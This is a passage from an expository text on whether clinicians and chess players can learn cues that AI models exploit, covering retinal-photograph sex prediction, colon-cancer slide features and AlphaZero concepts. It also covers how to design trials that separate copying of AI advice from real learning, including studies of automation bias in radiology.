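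People may nevertheless be able to interpret such patterns. In Zhou and Firestone's 2019 experiments, described earlier, people had to choose from a machine's own labels. Across eight experiments and five sets of images made to fool classifiers, they could often anticipate the machine's answer. Other researchers had described some of these images as unrecognisable to humans. But in 2020, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers reanalysed some of the data and ran new experiments. They found that the agreement was much weaker and depended heavily on which images and labels the experimenters chose. For some kinds of image, they found no agreement.

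The findings are compatible. Many of the images in Zhou and Firestone's experiments had visible shapes or textures that vaguely resembled the machine's label, whereas Ilyas and colleagues kept their changes too small to notice. People can apparently interpret more of what a classifier uses than they first report, but classifiers also use patterns too faint for people to see. Neither result shows which kind of pattern a particular medical model depends on, so the investigator has to test the cue that model uses.

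### From test result to probable cause

The table assumes that the investigator has already given the expert and the model the same inputs, and has dealt with time and inconsistency. An expert can get more than one of these results, because different causes may explain different cases.

| Test | Result | Probable cause | What to check first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eye tracking | She never fixated the abnormality | Poor search | Whether the sign occupies one spot at all |
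| Marking the spot | She recognises the abnormality | Poor search | How often she also says yes to marked healthy spots |
| Eye tracking with probability ratings | She looks for a long time, gives a raised probability, but reports nothing | A high threshold | Whether her ratings separate sick from healthy patients |
| Comparing readers | Some readers have both fewer misses and fewer false alarms | Differences in skill or effort | Whether the readers had comparable cases |
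| Algorithm trained on the cues experts record | It nearly matches the model | Badly weighed cues | Its score on new cases |
| Algorithm trained on the cues experts record | It falls far short of the model | A missing cue, or poor recording | Whether two experts record the same cues |
| Altered images | People see the difference and agree on a description | A visible cue that nobody had named | Whether independent ratings of real images track the model's predictions |
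| Altered images | People choose correctly but can't describe the difference | A visible cue without a name | Whether they can also do it with real images |
| Altered images, with practice and feedback | People do no better than guessing | A signal too faint for them to see | The number of pairs and the strength of the sign |

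## Teaching experts what the model found

A radiologist who can tell two altered scans apart may still be unable to use the difference on real patients. To find out, an investigator has to teach her the cue and then test her on new cases without showing her the model's output.

A higher score on an unaided test is the strongest evidence that people can extract a signal from the inputs. The radiologist can't copy the model's answers because she doesn't see them, and can't have memorised the outcomes because the cases are new. Failure is weaker evidence that people can't extract the signal, since the investigator may have taught the wrong cues, taught them badly or stopped too soon.

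### From a model to a lesson

The full procedure has four steps:

1. Study the model's predictions and write down every difference between cases that might explain them. Each candidate cue has to be specific enough to measure.
2. Measure the candidates in cases that played no part in training the model, and drop those that don't predict the outcome. Then measure the survivors in a second fresh set.
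3. Test the experts without help. Then teach them the surviving cues, using cases with known outcomes.
4. Test them again on new cases, with the same kind of question as before.

The second step is necessary because people who study a model's output for long enough will find patterns in noise. If an investigator tests 14 worthless candidates at the usual 5% level, there is about a 50% chance that at least one will pass. The second fresh set also corrects estimates of the cues' strength. A small sample exaggerates some differences and shrinks others, and the exaggerated ones are more likely to pass.

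### Telling men's retinas from women's

A retinal photograph shows the back of the eye, including the blood vessels, the optic disc (where the optic nerve leaves the eye) and the fovea (the point of sharpest vision). Ophthalmologists have examined retinas since the mid-1800s without learning to tell a man's from a woman's. In 2018, Poplin and colleagues reported a neural network that could do it with an AUC of 0.97. *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* (Korot, Pontikos and colleagues, 2021) reported an AUC of 0.93 with a tool that requires no programming.

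Identifying a patient's sex from a photograph suits a teaching experiment because the answer is already on record and ophthalmologists have had no practical need to learn the skill. Any skill they show after the lesson therefore probably came from it.

Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, carried out nearly the whole procedure. They developed a network to classify photographs of eyes as male or female, using 4,746 photographs of healthy eyes. Heat maps showed which areas most affected its predictions, mainly the optic disc and the vessels. Another program redrew photographs so that the network would classify them more strongly as one sex or the other. The "male" versions gained thick, vessel-like tubes and a sharper optic disc.

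The researchers used these pictures to list 14 candidate cues. Nine passed a first test on 100 new photographs, and five of those passed again on another 400. The table gives the average difference between men and women, in standard deviations, for six of the nine.

| Candidate cue | First 100 photographs | Next 400 photographs | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men have more branches in the vessel network | 1.07 | 0.27 | Yes |
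| Men have more nodes in the vessel network | 0.98 | 0.30 | Yes |
| Men's vessels have a greater total length | 0.79 | 0.21 | Yes |
| Vessels cover more of one quarter of the retina in men | 0.61 | 0.19 | Yes |
| The area around the optic disc is darker in men | 0.35 | 0.24 | Yes |
| The optic disc is larger in men | 0.71 | 0.12 | No |

All six differences shrank in the larger set, most by more than two-thirds. An investigator who stopped after the first 100 photographs would have taught four cues that later failed and greatly overestimated how useful the others were.

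### What the ophthalmologists learned

Delavari and colleagues then tested 26 ophthalmologists and 31 people who had never worked with retinal photographs. In each of 100 trials, participants saw a man's retina beside a woman's and tried to pick the man's, without learning whether they were right. They then had a lesson of about 15 minutes, with an illustrated presentation of the cues and 50 practice pairs with the correct answer shown. Afterward, they did another 100 trials without being shown the answers.

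| | Before the lesson | During practice | After the lesson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ophthalmologists | 51.6% | 74.3% | 65.9% |
| People without experience | 52.0% | 80.2% | 66.2% |

Neither group's scores were distinguishable from chance beforehand, and both groups improved by about 14 percentage points. The researchers report the ophthalmologists' improvement as an effect size, d, of 2.63, which is very large by the standards of psychology. But d is the improvement divided by the spread of the ophthalmologists' scores, which was only about 5 points. Most of that spread was probably luck, because people with identical skill would vary nearly that much on a 100-question test. Quadrupling the number of questions would roughly halve the variation due to luck and could push d above 5, even if nobody had learned anything more.

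The share of pairs a person gets right is her AUC, so the ophthalmologists went from 0.52 to 0.66. The network that supplied the cues had an AUC of 0.66 on one set of test photographs and 0.73 on another. The ophthalmologists therefore roughly matched that network, but they closed only about a third of the gap between their starting score and Poplin's 0.97. These comparisons are approximate because the people and the networks didn't judge the same photographs. The best networks also do less well on data from new sources. The accuracy of Korot and colleagues' model fell from 86.5% to 78.6% on patients from a specialist eye hospital, and *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology*, a review, describes another model with an AUC of only 0.80.

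Delavari and colleagues suggest that people may have learned everything the researchers extracted from the network, because the two scores are similar. But similar scores can come from different information. Based on the differences in the larger set, someone who measured the five confirmed cues perfectly and combined them in the best way would pick correctly in about 65% of pairs if the cues were unrelated. Three of the cues describe the same network of vessels, so the true figure is probably nearer 60%. The participants got 66%.

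They may have judged the vessels better by eye than the measuring software did, or the test may have used photographs with clearer differences. They may also have learned something else from the 50 practice pairs. The researchers don't specify in the main text whether the photographs in the final test were new to the participants. Reusing the practice photographs would have helped them a lot, unlike reusing those from the first test, since nobody had learned the answers to that test.

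Years of looking at retinas gave the ophthalmologists no advantage, before or after the lesson. Delavari and colleagues compare this with Biederman and Shiffrar's study of people learning to sex day-old chicks. Novices matched professionals soon after someone explained one distinguishing feature to them, even though the task was thought to take long experience. In both tasks, the main difficulty seems to have been finding out what to look for.

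### A lesson that barely worked

A different lesson on the same task was much less successful. Yamashita and colleagues had published *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* in 2020. They measured about 40 features suggested by clinical knowledge, such as the shape of the optic disc and the angles between vessels, in just over a hundred photographs of young adults. A formula that combined the useful features had an AUC of 0.78. The formula used exact measurements, which a person looking at a photograph doesn't have, so its AUC doesn't show that humans can use these features, despite the paper's title. Delavari and colleagues also object that testing so many features on one set of photographs, without correcting for the number of tests, makes false positives more likely.

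Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020) responded to that paper in a letter with the same title, *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, but they started from a network, which classified 82.9% of photographs correctly. They covered parts of each photograph with grey squares to see which areas affected the network's output. The area around the optic disc had a strong effect in 80% of 120 photographs. After looking through hundreds of photographs that the network had classified correctly, they noticed that the angles between certain vessels differed between men and women, as Yamashita and colleagues had also found.

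The researchers also tested whether the network was recognizing women by a pattern that no one could have checked for by eye. Each cell in a woman's retina normally uses only one of her two X chromosomes, which might produce a faint patchwork of light-sensitive cells. People with Turner syndrome are female but have a single X chromosome, so they can't have this patchwork. The network still classified 33 of 36 such patients as female, so the researchers rejected the explanation.

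They then taught the visible cues through an online quiz, which had a tutorial, 50 practice photographs with feedback and 50 test photographs without. About 210 people finished it, including 30 ophthalmologists. Their average test score was 54%, which was significantly better than guessing but closed only just over a tenth of the gap between guessing and the network's accuracy. The ophthalmologists did no better than the others.

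The best participants scored around 70%, but this is weak evidence that a few people had learned the skill well. If all 210 had a 54% chance of getting each question right, the best of them would still be expected to score a little over 70% by luck. Dieck and colleagues found that people who took the test several times improved, which is better evidence that longer practice helps.

Comparing 54% with 66% overstates the difference between the two lessons, because Delavari's participants compared two photographs and the quiz apparently asked about one at a time. By the bell-curve calculation used for the speech experiments, 66% on pairs corresponds to about 62% on single photographs. The remaining 8-point difference could reflect the different cues taught in the lessons, and volunteers taking an online quiz may also try less hard than participants in a laboratory study.

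### What the lessons left out

Some of the remaining gap comes from cues that nobody has named. Exact measurement of the known cues doesn't bring a formula up to the level of the best networks, so even a person with perfect eyesight for those cues would fall short. *Relationship between fundus sex index obtained using color fundus parameters*, a study of residents of the Japanese island of Kumejima, gives 80.4% for a formula of this kind against 97% for AI and concludes that the known measurements are insufficient. (The 97% appears to be Poplin's AUC, so the two figures may not be on the same scale.)

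*Gender Prediction for a Multiethnic Population via Deep Learning* (Betzler, Yang and colleagues, 2021) compared models trained on photographs of different parts of the retina, and the models did best when the optic disc was in the centre. With that result, a teacher could direct students to the optic disc but still couldn't tell them which cues to look for.

Other parts of the signal may be invisible to people. Korot and colleagues ran their model on 714 photographs that specialists had rejected because the main structures weren't clear enough, and it still identified the patient's sex correctly in 77.0%. The researchers think it was using variations in brightness too subtle to see. That is plausible, but they didn't test whether anyone could learn to classify those photographs.

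A cue may also work only for some patients. In *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters*, Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues (2023) followed a group of schoolchildren. The named cues predicted sex with an AUC of 0.56, barely better than guessing, when the children were 8.5 years old on average, and 0.73 three years later. An ophthalmologist who learned the cues from adults would do badly with young children, even if she had learned them well.

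Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2025) returned to the subject in *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*, training two networks to predict sex from photographs of eyes with diabetic damage. They matched the men and women for age, ethnicity, blood sugar control and severity of disease. The networks had AUCs of 0.72 and 0.75, and their heat maps highlighted the central retina in women and the optic disc and outer vessels in men. The researchers suggest that diabetes may damage men's and women's eyes differently, with women at higher risk of swelling in the central retina.

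They present this as a hypothesis, and it is still at the first step of the procedure. In the earlier study, nine of the 14 candidates from such pictures failed one of the two later checks. Teaching the new pattern to ophthalmologists now would be premature, especially because it could affect how they treat patients.

### Four grandmasters and AlphaZero

People have been learning from machines for longer in chess, where the learners can be the best players in the world. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, became far stronger than any human by playing against itself. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to extract ideas from it that human players didn't have, without specifying those ideas in advance.

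Before it moves, AlphaZero explores many possible continuations and chooses one. The researchers recorded the activity inside its neural network along the chosen line (z⁺) and along a line it had rejected (z⁻). They then looked for a list of weights, v, that satisfied

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t,

while keeping the sum of the weights' absolute values as small as possible, which sets most of them to zero. Each such v is a candidate concept, meaning something that the chosen line has more of than the rejected one. (For ideas about avoiding something, the inequality is reversed.) To find difficult ideas, the researchers used positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, one clearly stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move.

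Most candidates didn't survive the next two filters:

- **Can another program learn it?** The researchers took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.
- **Is it new to people?** They checked whether v was easier to rebuild from patterns in AlphaZero's games than from patterns in grandmasters' games. This removed 27.1% of the rest.

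About 17 of every 1,000 candidates would pass both filters. The second filter shows only that a concept fits AlphaZero's games better than human games. A grandmaster might know the idea but seldom have the chance to play it.

In one example, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a sensible square near the centre. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further along the same diagonal, which provoked Black to move a pawn, and then retreated to the grandmaster's square. The pawn move weakened Black's king just enough for White to give up the queen several moves later and come out ahead. Chess players have long known about provoking weaknesses, but the researchers thought combining that idea with this kind of sacrifice might be new.

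The four students were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, all past or present world champions according to the researchers. Each studied three or four concepts. They attempted four puzzles per concept, then saw AlphaZero's preferred lines for them, and finally attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody described the concepts to them or told them which puzzles belonged together. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

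| Grandmaster (anonymous) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error is too small. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two, so it must be at least about 0.32. If the puzzles are treated as independent, chance alone would produce a change as large as the reported gain about one time in 50. The gain is probably still real, but less certain than they suggest.

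A real gain doesn't prove that the players learned the concepts. They may have learned that the answers in this study tended to be strange, and looked for stranger moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that players at this level already look for unusual ideas and would be less affected than weaker players. They ruled out the equivalent problem for the computer student by also training it on random positions from AlphaZero's games, which helped it much less than positions chosen for the concept, but they didn't run this comparison with the grandmasters.

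The scoring is also a problem because AlphaZero supplied both the lesson and the correct answers, so the test measures agreement with AlphaZero. AlphaZero is so much stronger than any human that agreeing with it will usually mean playing better, but in some positions two moves may be equally good. An independent outcome would be more convincing, such as whether a strong chess program wins more often from the positions reached by the players' new moves.

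The score can also miss learning. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, an earlier version of the paper, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) noted that after the lesson the players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments but chose another one. They suspected that the players had preferred familiar strategies. They also described one player who apparently didn't learn a concept about gaining space on the board while behind in material. The player had found AlphaZero's move in one puzzle before the lesson but rejected AlphaZero's move in a different puzzle afterwards.

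### Tumour cells beside fat

Wulczyn and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning*, trained a model to predict from microscope slides which patients with colon cancer would die of it within five years. Because the outcome is survival, the correct answer doesn't depend on the model's or an expert's judgment. The model's AUC was about 0.70. Standard measures such as tumour stage and grade explained only 18% of the variation in its predictions.

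To find out what else the model was using, the researchers had another network group small pieces of the slides by how similar they looked. The amount of each group in a patient's slides explained roughly three-quarters of the variation in the model's predictions. The group most strongly linked to a high predicted risk showed clusters of poorly developed tumour cells next to fat. People could learn to recognise this pattern with at least 87% accuracy.

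L'Imperio and colleagues (2023), in *Pathologist Validation of a Machine Learning–Derived Feature for Colon Cancer Risk Stratification*, then tested whether pathologists' own scores for this feature predicted survival. Two pathologists examined slides from 258 patients at an Italian hospital whose data hadn't contributed to the model, and found the feature in 120 of them. At any given time, those patients were about 1.55 times as likely to die as patients without it at the same stage of cancer (95% interval 1.07 to 2.25). For patients in whom it was widespread, the figure was 1.87. The two pathologists agreed on whether it was widespread in 90% of cases.

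The pathologists scored new patients without seeing any model output, and their scores predicted the outcome, so this meets the main requirement of an unaided test. But the study answers a narrower question than the retinal one, because the pathologists scored a single feature and didn't estimate anyone's chance of survival. We therefore can't tell whether their prognoses would have improved. A pathologist who already considers how a tumour invades the surrounding fat might gain little from a separate score for it.

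### Separating the cues from the practice

Delavari's participants received both cues from the network and 50 practice pairs with correct answers, so it is unclear which helped them. Feedback alone can have a large effect. In Ludwig and Mullainathan's study of mug shots, people's accuracy on altered faces rose to nearly 70% when the researchers told them whether each choice was right.

The control that most of these studies lack is a feedback-only group, which studies the same cases with the same correct answers for the same length of time but receives no cues from the model. A complete experiment would assign people at random to four groups:

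| Group | What it receives between the two tests | Invented final score |
|---|---|---|
| Retest only | Nothing | 52% |
| Feedback only | Practice cases with correct answers | 60% |
| Feedback and false cues | The same, plus plausible cues that don't predict the outcome | 59% |
| Feedback and real cues | The same, plus the cues from the model | 66% |

With these results, practice would account for 8 points of the improvement and the model's cues for another 6. A researcher who tested only the last group, before and after, would have credited all 14 points to the cues. The false cues test whether people improve just from having a theory and a reason to look carefully.

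Investigators need to compare groups with and without real cues to find out whether experts learned anything from the model. The comparison matters less if they only want to know whether people can extract the signal. A group given only feedback can show that as convincingly as a group given cues, by doing well on new cases. That result would mean the experts had lacked experience, which a hospital could supply from its own records without a model.

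In chess, the feedback-only players would study AlphaZero's solutions to equally difficult positions that had no concept in common. They would learn to expect strange moves just as the other players would, so any advantage for those who studied one concept at a time would have to come from the concept. Strong amateurs could take part, since few world champions are available.

For retinal photographs, the control would need few participants. After the lesson, scores in each of Delavari's groups had a standard deviation of about 4 points. With that much variation, a study would need about a dozen people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference between two lessons, and about 65 per group for a 2-point difference.

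### Remembering the lesson

None of these teaching studies retested people weeks later. Delavari's participants took their final test soon after a 15-minute lesson, and even then the ophthalmologists scored 8 points lower than in practice and the others 14 points lower. The researchers suggest that what people learned from feedback may not have lasted into the final test. The practice photographs may also have been easier. Either way, the 66% is weak evidence of what an ophthalmologist would remember after a month of ordinary work without reminders of the cues.

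An investigator can measure whether the skill lasts by testing everyone again after a month or more, on a third set of cases and without a refresher. The retest should include the retest-only group, since people may improve just by getting used to the test. If the taught groups have fallen back to that group's level, the first result still shows that people can perceive the signal, but a hospital that wants to rely on the skill will have to keep retraining its staff.

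## Testing assistance at the moment of judgement

A hospital could show radiologists the model's output while they read each scan, instead of retraining them every few months. Their accuracy would probably rise, but some or all of the rise could come from deference, meaning that they copied the model's answer without seeing the evidence for it. A radiologist who copied every answer from a model that is right 90% of the time would also be right 90% of the time, without looking at the scans. With extraction, a radiologist uses the output to find evidence that she can judge for herself, so she might notice when the model is wrong.

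A total score can't show whether people who see an AI's prediction notice something new in the inputs or copy the AI. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. People alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and people who saw the AI's prediction 69%. Someone could also score 69% without noticing anything new, by copying the AI on a random 78% of the reviews and judging the rest alone.

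The same experimenters asked people to classify birds in photographs. People alone scored 81%, the AI 73%, and people with the AI 90%. Copying the AI at random can't explain this, because it would give a score between 73% and 81%. But the higher score still doesn't prove that anyone saw more in the photographs. If people and the AI make their mistakes independently, at least one of them is right for about 95% of the birds, so people could have reached 90% by copying the AI mainly when they were unsure.

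### The arms of a trial

To separate deference from extraction, an investigator needs several arms, which are the conditions a trial compares.

| What the expert gets | What the arm is for |
|---|---|
| The inputs alone | The baseline |
| The inputs alone, with extra time | Shows how much of any improvement comes from a longer or second look |
| The model's answer | Measures the effect of the answer, including copying |
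| The answer with an explanation | Shows what the explanation adds to the answer |
| Highlighted evidence, but no answer | Leaves her nothing to copy |
| A wrong answer planted in some cases | Shows how often she follows the model when she shouldn't |

The fifth arm works only if every scan, including the healthy ones, has the same number of marks. Otherwise the number of marks could reveal the answer.

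Investigators can estimate how often an expert copies a model's answers by planting errors among them. Suppose an expert is right about 70% of yes-or-no cases alone, and is shown planted wrong answers on a random selection of them. If she is right about only 42% of those cases, she has given up 40% of her correct answers. If she copied equally often when the model was right, she would score 70 + 0.4 × 30 = 82% on those cases. If she scores 90% instead, indiscriminate copying can't explain the additional 8 points. She may have checked the answers against the evidence, or copied more often when she was unsure. If highlights without answers also improve her score, the first explanation becomes more likely.

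The wrong answers should be assigned to randomly chosen cases because a model's real errors tend to fall on difficult ones. *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (2024) tested 69 physicians with several kinds of AI output and with none. The physicians were less accurate on the cases the AI got wrong even when they hadn't seen its prediction. An investigator who uses a model's real errors therefore has to compare assisted and unaided judgements of the same cases, or she will blame the model for mistakes that experts would have made anyway.

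### Crossover and between-subject designs

Each expert works in one arm of a between-subject design but in several arms of a crossover design, so in a crossover the differences in skill between experts largely cancel out. Suppose radiologists' true accuracies have a standard deviation of 8 points, and chance adds an error with a standard deviation of 5 points to each score. If assistance helps all radiologists equally, measuring its effect with a standard error of 2 points would take about 90 of them in a two-arm between-subject design and about 13 in a crossover.

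In a crossover, one session can affect the next. Suppose unaided accuracy is 70%, assistance raises it to 78%, and practice adds 4 points to whichever session comes second. Assistance will seem to add 12 points if everyone starts unaided, but only 4 if everyone starts with assistance. Assigning half of the experts to each order and averaging the two results gives the correct 8.

Averaging the two orders doesn't help if experts learn from the assistance. If what they learn in the assisted session raises their scores in a later unaided session by 3 points, the two orders give 12 points and 1 point, and their average is 6.5. The investigator can check for this learning by comparing the change in unaided scores from before to after assistance with the change in a group that worked unaided both times. A lasting improvement on new cases would be evidence of extraction, so it is worth measuring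 even though it complicates the comparison.

A washout period, a gap between sessions, gives experts time to forget the cases. It doesn't remove the effects of practice or learning, so the study still needs to vary the order.

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, used three designs to study 227 professional radiologists. In one, each radiologist worked in four conditions in random order and never saw the same patient twice. In another, each radiologist judged every patient in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings. In the third, radiologists always judged a patient without the AI before seeing its prediction. The researchers found no effect of order on the quality of diagnoses, although radiologists got faster as they became familiar with the software. This is reassuring for this task, but a different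 kind of assistance might teach people more and so affect their later judgements.

### People with AI against the better of the two

Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis covered 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each reported the performance of people alone, AI alone and people with AI. The researchers expressed differences as Hedges' g, roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation.

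| Comparison | Hedges' g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI, against people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| People with AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| The same, where people were better alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |

In the experiments where the AI did better than people, people improved with its help but did worse than if they had copied all its answers. Copying only some of the answers would produce this pattern, even if people extracted no more information from the inputs. In the experiments where people did better than the AI, people with its help did better than either did alone. That requires either extracting more information or some skill in choosing when to copy. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when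 to trust the AI.

The +0.64 may be too high, because the researchers found signs that studies were more likely to be published if AI had helped people. They found no such signs for the comparison with the better of the person or the AI alone. Results also varied greatly between experiments, so the averages are a poor guide to any particular task. About 85% of the results came from tasks where people chose from a fixed set of options, as in most diagnosis, and in these tasks the combination did worse than the better of the two (−0.27). For tasks such as writing text or making images, the estimate was positive (+0.19) but not clearly different from zero.

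The meta-analysis found no significant difference between experiments that showed people an explanation or the AI's confidence and those that didn't. But the experiments also varied in many other ways, so it is weaker evidence about explanations than an experiment that randomly assigns them.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Agarwal and colleagues gave their radiologists the AI's estimated probability of each condition on a chest X-ray. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but seeing its estimates didn't improve their diagnoses on average. Their probabilities moved towards the AI's, so they hadn't ignored the estimates. Their diagnoses improved when the AI's estimates were very certain and got worse when they were uncertain. Giving the radiologists the patient's clinical history, which the AI didn't have, did improve their diagnoses.

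The researchers attribute the failure to two mistakes. Radiologists gave the AI's estimates too little weight, and they treated those estimates as independent of what they had seen themselves. In the researchers' model, only the second mistake can make assistance harmful, because a person who moves even a little towards good advice still gains something.

Suppose 20% of patients have a condition, and a certain shadow on the X-ray raises the probability to 50%. The radiologist and the AI both detect the shadow, and the AI gives an estimate of 50%. If the AI used no other information, the correct probability is still 50%. But a radiologist who treats the AI's estimate as new evidence will count the shadow twice and arrive at 80%, which raises her expected Brier penalty from 0.25 to 0.34. If she gives the estimate half the weight that independent evidence would deserve, she arrives at 67%, with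 an expected penalty of 0.28. In such cases, persuading radiologists to trust the AI more would make their diagnoses worse, unless they also learned to allow for the shared evidence.

Amin and colleagues express the effect of assistance as the value of the AI's new information minus the loss from using it badly. In their model, a person who counts shared evidence twice still benefits from assistance if little of the AI's information overlaps with her own. When the overlap is moderate, a strong AI improves her decisions and a weak one makes them worse. When the overlap is high, either the unaided person or the AI alone always does better than the assisted person. The overlap isn't always high when the expert and the model have the same inputs, because the model may have found cues that the expert doesn't know. Assistance is therefore most promising where the model's added value is high, which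 an investigator can check before the trial.

The study used the combined opinion of five experienced chest radiologists as the correct answer for each X-ray, because most of the conditions have no definitive test. A radiologist who learned a valid sign that those five didn't recognise therefore couldn't get credit for it.

An average effect of zero can also result from gains for some radiologists and losses for others. The effect of AI assistance varied substantially among 140 radiologists who judged 15 kinds of finding on chest X-rays with and without it. Neither years of experience nor specialising in chest radiology nor previous use of AI tools predicted who would benefit.

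Radiologists with the largest unaided errors seemed to gain the most from assistance when the researchers calculated error and gain from the same cases. But a radiologist who was unlucky on her unaided readings will usually do better next time, whatever help she gets. When the researchers used separate cases for the two figures, the relationship was no longer significant.

### Advice in routine use

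*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) also found, in an experiment, that people gave AI recommendations too little weight when revising their beliefs. This underuse may fade when people use the same system for years. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced software that detects pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the embolisms the software flagged at first, but only 12% by the second year.

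The radiologists may have learned to see what the software was detecting, or they may have stopped checking its findings. Agreement would rise in either case, and it would also rise if the software had improved. Patients' mortality didn't change, but few deaths are likely to depend on one disputed reading, so this is weak evidence about accuracy. Some radiologists rejected half of the software's positive findings while others accepted nearly all of them, so at least some radiologists must have been giving the software the wrong weight. The hospital could better judge whether the radiologists had learned from the software by hiding its output on a random sample of scans and comparing their accuracy on such scans before and after two years of use.

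### Planted and real errors

Dratsch and colleagues measured deference directly in *Automation Bias in Mammography*. Twenty-seven radiologists assigned 50 mammograms to categories of suspicion after seeing suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The results below come from *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning.

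| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was correct | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Both columns are assisted readings, so the difference between them combines the harm from wrong suggestions with any benefit from correct ones. But such large differences are hard to explain unless even very experienced radiologists deferred a lot to the suggestions.

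In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers judged 20 scans of blood vessels in the brain both with and without AI, a comparison the mammogram figures lack. When the AI had marked a harmless vessel as an aneurysm (a bulge in the artery wall), the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated unremarkable fell from 63.3% without AI to 23.3% with it. For very experienced readers, the share stayed at 63.3%. Each figure comes from only 30 readings, so experience may protect readers less than the results suggest.

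A wrong answer can also make an expert look less carefully. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study that tracked radiologists' eyes. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports that the test set had 60 mammograms, including 14 with AI misses and 14 with false alarms. When the AI had missed a cancer, the radiologists' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%. They were less likely to fixate on the cancer and looked at it for less time. *Automation bias in action* (2026), a conference abstract on the same question, found that false alarms had a much smaller effect on gaze, shortening the average fixation from 0.56 to 0.54 seconds.

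Assistance can replace an expert's own work of extracting information from the inputs, but it can also reduce how much she extracts. A radiologist who reads less of a mammogram because the AI marked it as normal will miss evidence she could have found alone. Total accuracy can still rise if the AI is usually right, which is another reason to report results separately for cases where it is wrong.

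An expert can reason well and still follow wrong advice. If a model is right 95% of the time and she can't tell which 5% it gets wrong, her best policy may be to follow it every time, including when the investigator has planted an error. An expert could also follow planted errors yet give the model too little weight overall, so studies that find deference don't contradict those that find underuse.

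### Heatmaps and planted errors

An explanation might protect experts from wrong advice by letting them check it. Filippo Pesapane and colleagues tested this in 2026 with six breast radiologists and 200 mammogram examinations, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*. The radiologists read the examinations first alone, then with AI recommendations, then with recommendations and heatmaps showing which areas had influenced the model, with at least a month between sessions. The researchers had shifted 30% of the recommendations by one category without telling the radiologists.

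| Share of altered cases in which the radiologist followed the AI | Recommendation only | With heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| AI shown before her own decision | 36.1% | 17.8% |
| AI shown after her own decision | 33.9% | 17.2% |

Deciding before seeing the AI's answer gave radiologists surprisingly little protection against deferring to it. The second row is clearer evidence of deference than the first because it counts radiologists who changed a correct first impression, while some of those in the first row might have chosen the wrong category without the AI.

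The heatmaps appear to have halved deference to the AI, but the heatmap session was the last of three, so the radiologists were seeing the examinations for the third time and may have learned to distrust the AI. Randomising the order of the sessions would have tested this. The size of the effect is also uncertain, because the odds of following the AI fell by 62% in the raw counts for the first row but by 44% in the study's adjusted estimate.

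The heatmaps may also have made the false recommendations easier to spot than real errors would be. The researchers falsified the recommendations, but AuntMinnieEurope doesn't describe any change to the heatmaps. If the heatmaps still came from the original analysis, they could conflict with the false recommendations. When a model makes a real mistake, its heatmap will come from the same mistaken analysis and may make the mistake look more convincing. A better test would include real errors as well as falsified recommendations.

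### Marked regions in retinal photographs

*An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy* (Djoumessi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared providing a model's answer alone with providing the answer and its evidence. The model detects diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina from diabetes. It scores small patches of a photograph separately and averages the scores, so the patches with the highest scores contributed most to its answer. Heatmaps for ordinary neural networks are computed afterwards and may not match what the network used.

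Six ophthalmologists, three of them authors of the study, judged sets of 60 photographs in three conditions.

| | Alone | With the model's answer | With the answer and marked regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| All photographs | 61.1% | 75.8% | 78.6% |
| Healthy eyes | 56.7% | 84.2% | 81.7% |
| Mild retinopathy | 48.3% | 61.7% | 73.3% |
| Time per photograph | 15.2 s | 15.9 s | 11.7 s |

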